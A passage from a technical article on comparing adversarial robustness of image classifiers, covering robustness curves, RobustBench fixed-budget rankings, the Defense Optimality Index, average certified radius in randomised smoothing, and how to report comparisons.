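| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 25% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 1.0 | 25% | 0% |

The mean favours A, but 92.5% of A's total distance comes from one image. The median favours B. The two curves cross at 0.6, so the better model depends on how large a change the attacker can make. If the attacker has to keep changes below 0.5 to escape notice, B is clearly better, because at a budget of 0.5 it protects 100% of the images and A protects 25%. If the attacker can make changes of 1.0, A still protects one image (25%) and B protects none.

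The mean, the median and robust accuracy can rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross. If one model's curve is never below the other's, its mean and median are at least as high, and so is its robust accuracy at every budget. ρ_adv can still rank the other model higher, because it gives more weight to dark images.

### Fixed budgets and RobustBench

Most published comparisons use one point on the curve, at a fixed budget. Each image counts as either a success or a failure, so one huge distance can't dominate the score. A small budget also keeps the true class of most images unchanged. The test takes less compute because an attack can stop working on an image as soon as it finds any successful perturbation within the budget. Adversarial training usually needs a budget, and developers tend to test with the one they trained for.

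The best-known ranking is *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. They observed that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness had often left it unclear which defences worked, and they attribute this to error-prone evaluations that overestimate robustness. They run AutoAttack on every network with a standard limit on perturbation size. Eligible networks must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and run no optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, RobustBench ranks the network by the new, lower robustness figure.

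In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust networks in the four main rankings, and the newest network was from 2024. The table gives the accuracy of the leading network in each ranking.

| Ranking | Networks | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
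| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 leads the largest ranking, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Bunzel instead names MeanSparse as the most robust, with 75.28%. MeanSparse is the Bartoldson network with an added operator that makes its internal features sparser.

The two sources disagree because Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure. A stronger attack, which replaces the operator's gradient with a usable one, reduced MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse likewise fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, and RobustBench ranks it behind the network it modifies. The operator seemed to add 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but by the best known figures both modified networks are slightly less robust than the originals. One older defence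 on the CIFAR-10 list dropped from 18.5% to 7.4% under stronger attacks.

A ranking by robust accuracy also omits how much accuracy robust networks lose on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. On average, the robust networks were less accurate on unperturbed images by 7.9 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking, 4.0 in the ℓ2 ranking, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary networks' figures come from published results with various training methods.

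Because of this tradeoff, the curves of ordinary and robust networks usually cross. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 has 94.78% accuracy on unperturbed images, 1.1 points above the leading robust network, but its accuracy falls to zero by a perturbation size of 8/255.

### How far rankings depend on the budget

Scionis and colleagues object that a ranking at one budget can mislead even among robust networks. They ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks at ten budgets each, with 1,000 images per network, and ranked the networks at each budget. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking across the budgets. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ perturbations, all ten moved by at least two places.

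The ranking of two models can reverse even when the gap between them is large. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, while a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together had 58.9%. At a larger budget, the second network had the higher robust accuracy.

Counting the places networks move in the ranking somewhat overstates the problem. At very small budgets, the ranking is close to that by clean accuracy, and at very large ones it depends on the few images still classified correctly. At intermediate budgets, many networks are nearly tied. Seven of the 20 had robust accuracies between 62% and 68% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and with 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A small change in accuracy can therefore move a network several places.

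Crossings above the standard budget were also rare in ℓ∞, where Scionis and colleagues report only one pair, both ImageNet networks. Most of the ranking changes in ℓ∞ presumably came from smaller budgets, so RobustBench's ℓ∞ rankings may mostly hold for larger perturbations.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest attack distance that any network in the pool achieved. These distances define an ideal curve, the defense frontier, and the index is

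DOI = area under the network's curve / area under the defense frontier.

Both areas extend to the budget where the frontier reaches zero, so no distance is cut off. By the area identity, the index therefore equals the network's mean distance divided by the mean of the best distances in the pool.

If the pool contains models A and B, the best distances are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 3.7, with a mean of 1.375. A scores 1.0/1.375 = 73% and B scores 0.6/1.375 = 44%. The denominator is the same for every network, so the index always ranks networks by their mean distance. Adding a more robust network to the pool can lower the other networks' scores without changing their order.

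Dividing each image's distance by the best distance for that image before averaging would give the opposite result. A reaches a sixth of the best distance on three images and all of it on the fourth, for an average of 37.5%. B reaches all of it on three images and 16% on the fourth, for an average of 79%. This method limits the influence of any one image, but adding a network to the pool could change how the other networks rank against each other.

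Using the index therefore means weighting all budgets equally instead of choosing one. This greatly changes the rank of some networks. A network trained against ℓ1 changes was 14th at the standard ℓ2 budget but third in ℓ2 by the index, and the network trained against three norms together rose from 16th to seventh. The index also needs a separate ranking for each norm. The ℓ1-trained network was in the top three in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th in ℓ∞.

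The scores barely depended on how long the attacks ran. The order was the same after 4,000 forward and backward passes as after 12,000 for six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm.

A more serious problem is that a model can raise its index by keeping its answer after the true class has changed. Suppose people start to see a different object in A's fourth image at a distance of 1.5. A perfect classifier would change its answer there, but A keeps its old answer until 3.7, and the extra 2.2 raises its index. Capping every distance at 1.5, which is equivalent to measuring the area only up to that budget, gives A a mean of 0.45 and B a mean of 0.6. B stays ahead for any cap below 2.1.

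This could affect real rankings. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the best networks in the pool still had a robust accuracy of about 68% at 8/255, so their curves extend well past a budget at which people already misread some images. The frontier makes the problem worse because it takes the largest distance for each image, so the most insensitive network counts as the ideal. Scionis and colleagues don't include this problem among the three limitations they list for their method. Recomputing the index with a cut-off would show how much the order changes.

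### Average certified radius

Researchers in randomised smoothing similarly disagree about the average certified radius. This score averages the certified radius over all images, counting misclassified images as zero. For an image that the smoothed classifier gets right, the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy, which is the share of images certified correct at each radius.

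Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the score. They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. It gives every noisy copy of an input the same answer, so taking more copies pushes p towards 1, and Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

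They compare this constant classifier with one that answers correctly on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, and so classifies every image correctly after the majority vote. With two equally common classes and σ = 1, the average radius depends on the number of noisy copies as follows.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
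| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead.

Sun and colleagues also showed that training can exploit the score by concentrating on easy images. They modified the simplest training method, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images. After an initial phase, their version discards the images that the network usually gets wrong under noise, shows the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network. On CIFAR-10, this gave a higher average certified radius than any earlier method they tested. The table gives the certified accuracy at several radii for σ = 0.5.

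| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Focused on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The curves cross between 0.25 and 0.5. The second network has a 35% larger average radius, but its accuracy without an attack is 9.4 percentage points lower. Earlier specialised methods show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that scores well but never learns certain difficult faces.

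They found that, of ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that tuned or designed their own networks and claimed the best results, seven based that claim on the average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Part of Sun and colleagues' criticism depends on what one wants to measure. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image. They count this as a bias towards easy images, but the larger radius is a real gain because it rules out adversarial perturbations that the old certificate did not cover. The average is a poor guide to how many images a classifier protects, though they accept that the specialised methods have made progress at large radii.

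They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level separately for each. They suggest reporting the distribution of p instead if studies use different numbers of noisy copies. One classifier is then clearly better than another if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, at least as many of its images have p above the threshold.

### Reporting a comparison

A sound comparison of two networks starts with their whole robustness curves, from clean accuracy at a budget of zero to the budget at which both networks' accuracy reaches zero. It uses the same images, attacks and computing limits for both networks, and gives a separate curve for each norm. It also states the pixel scale and assigns a distance of zero to images that are misclassified before any attack. Images on which an attack fails stay in the results, recorded as failures.

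Plotting the curves also shows whether they cross. If they don't, a single score is safe to use. If they do, evaluators have to explain which budgets matter and why. Where there is evidence about how large a change people tolerate, marking that budget on the plot separates useful robustness from excessive insensitivity. Anyone who still wants a mean can compute the area under each curve only up to that budget.

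Small differences need particular care. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests networks on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR images and omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's, and only 0.6 points separate the top two networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking.

Two networks can also have identical curves but fail on different images, so distances for individual images are worth publishing. In the exact measurements by Carlini, Katz and colleagues, for example, adversarial training raised the average distance but shortened the distance for some images.

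Comparing models that don't choose from a fixed list of classes also requires defining which outputs count as different answers. Without that definition, a vision-language model that describes a picture in free text has no decision boundary.

Even identical testing doesn't prove which network is more robust, since an attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that fools a network. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which one network's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 passes is below another's after 12,000. They conclude that the first network is less robust at every perturbation size and needs no further testing. More passes could only lower its curve, but a stronger attack might lower the other network's curve below it. Proving the order at a given perturbation size requires a certificate for the better network and an attack on the worse one. If a certificate guarantees the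 better network a robust accuracy of at least 60% and an attack reduces the other's to 50%, no later attack can reverse the order.
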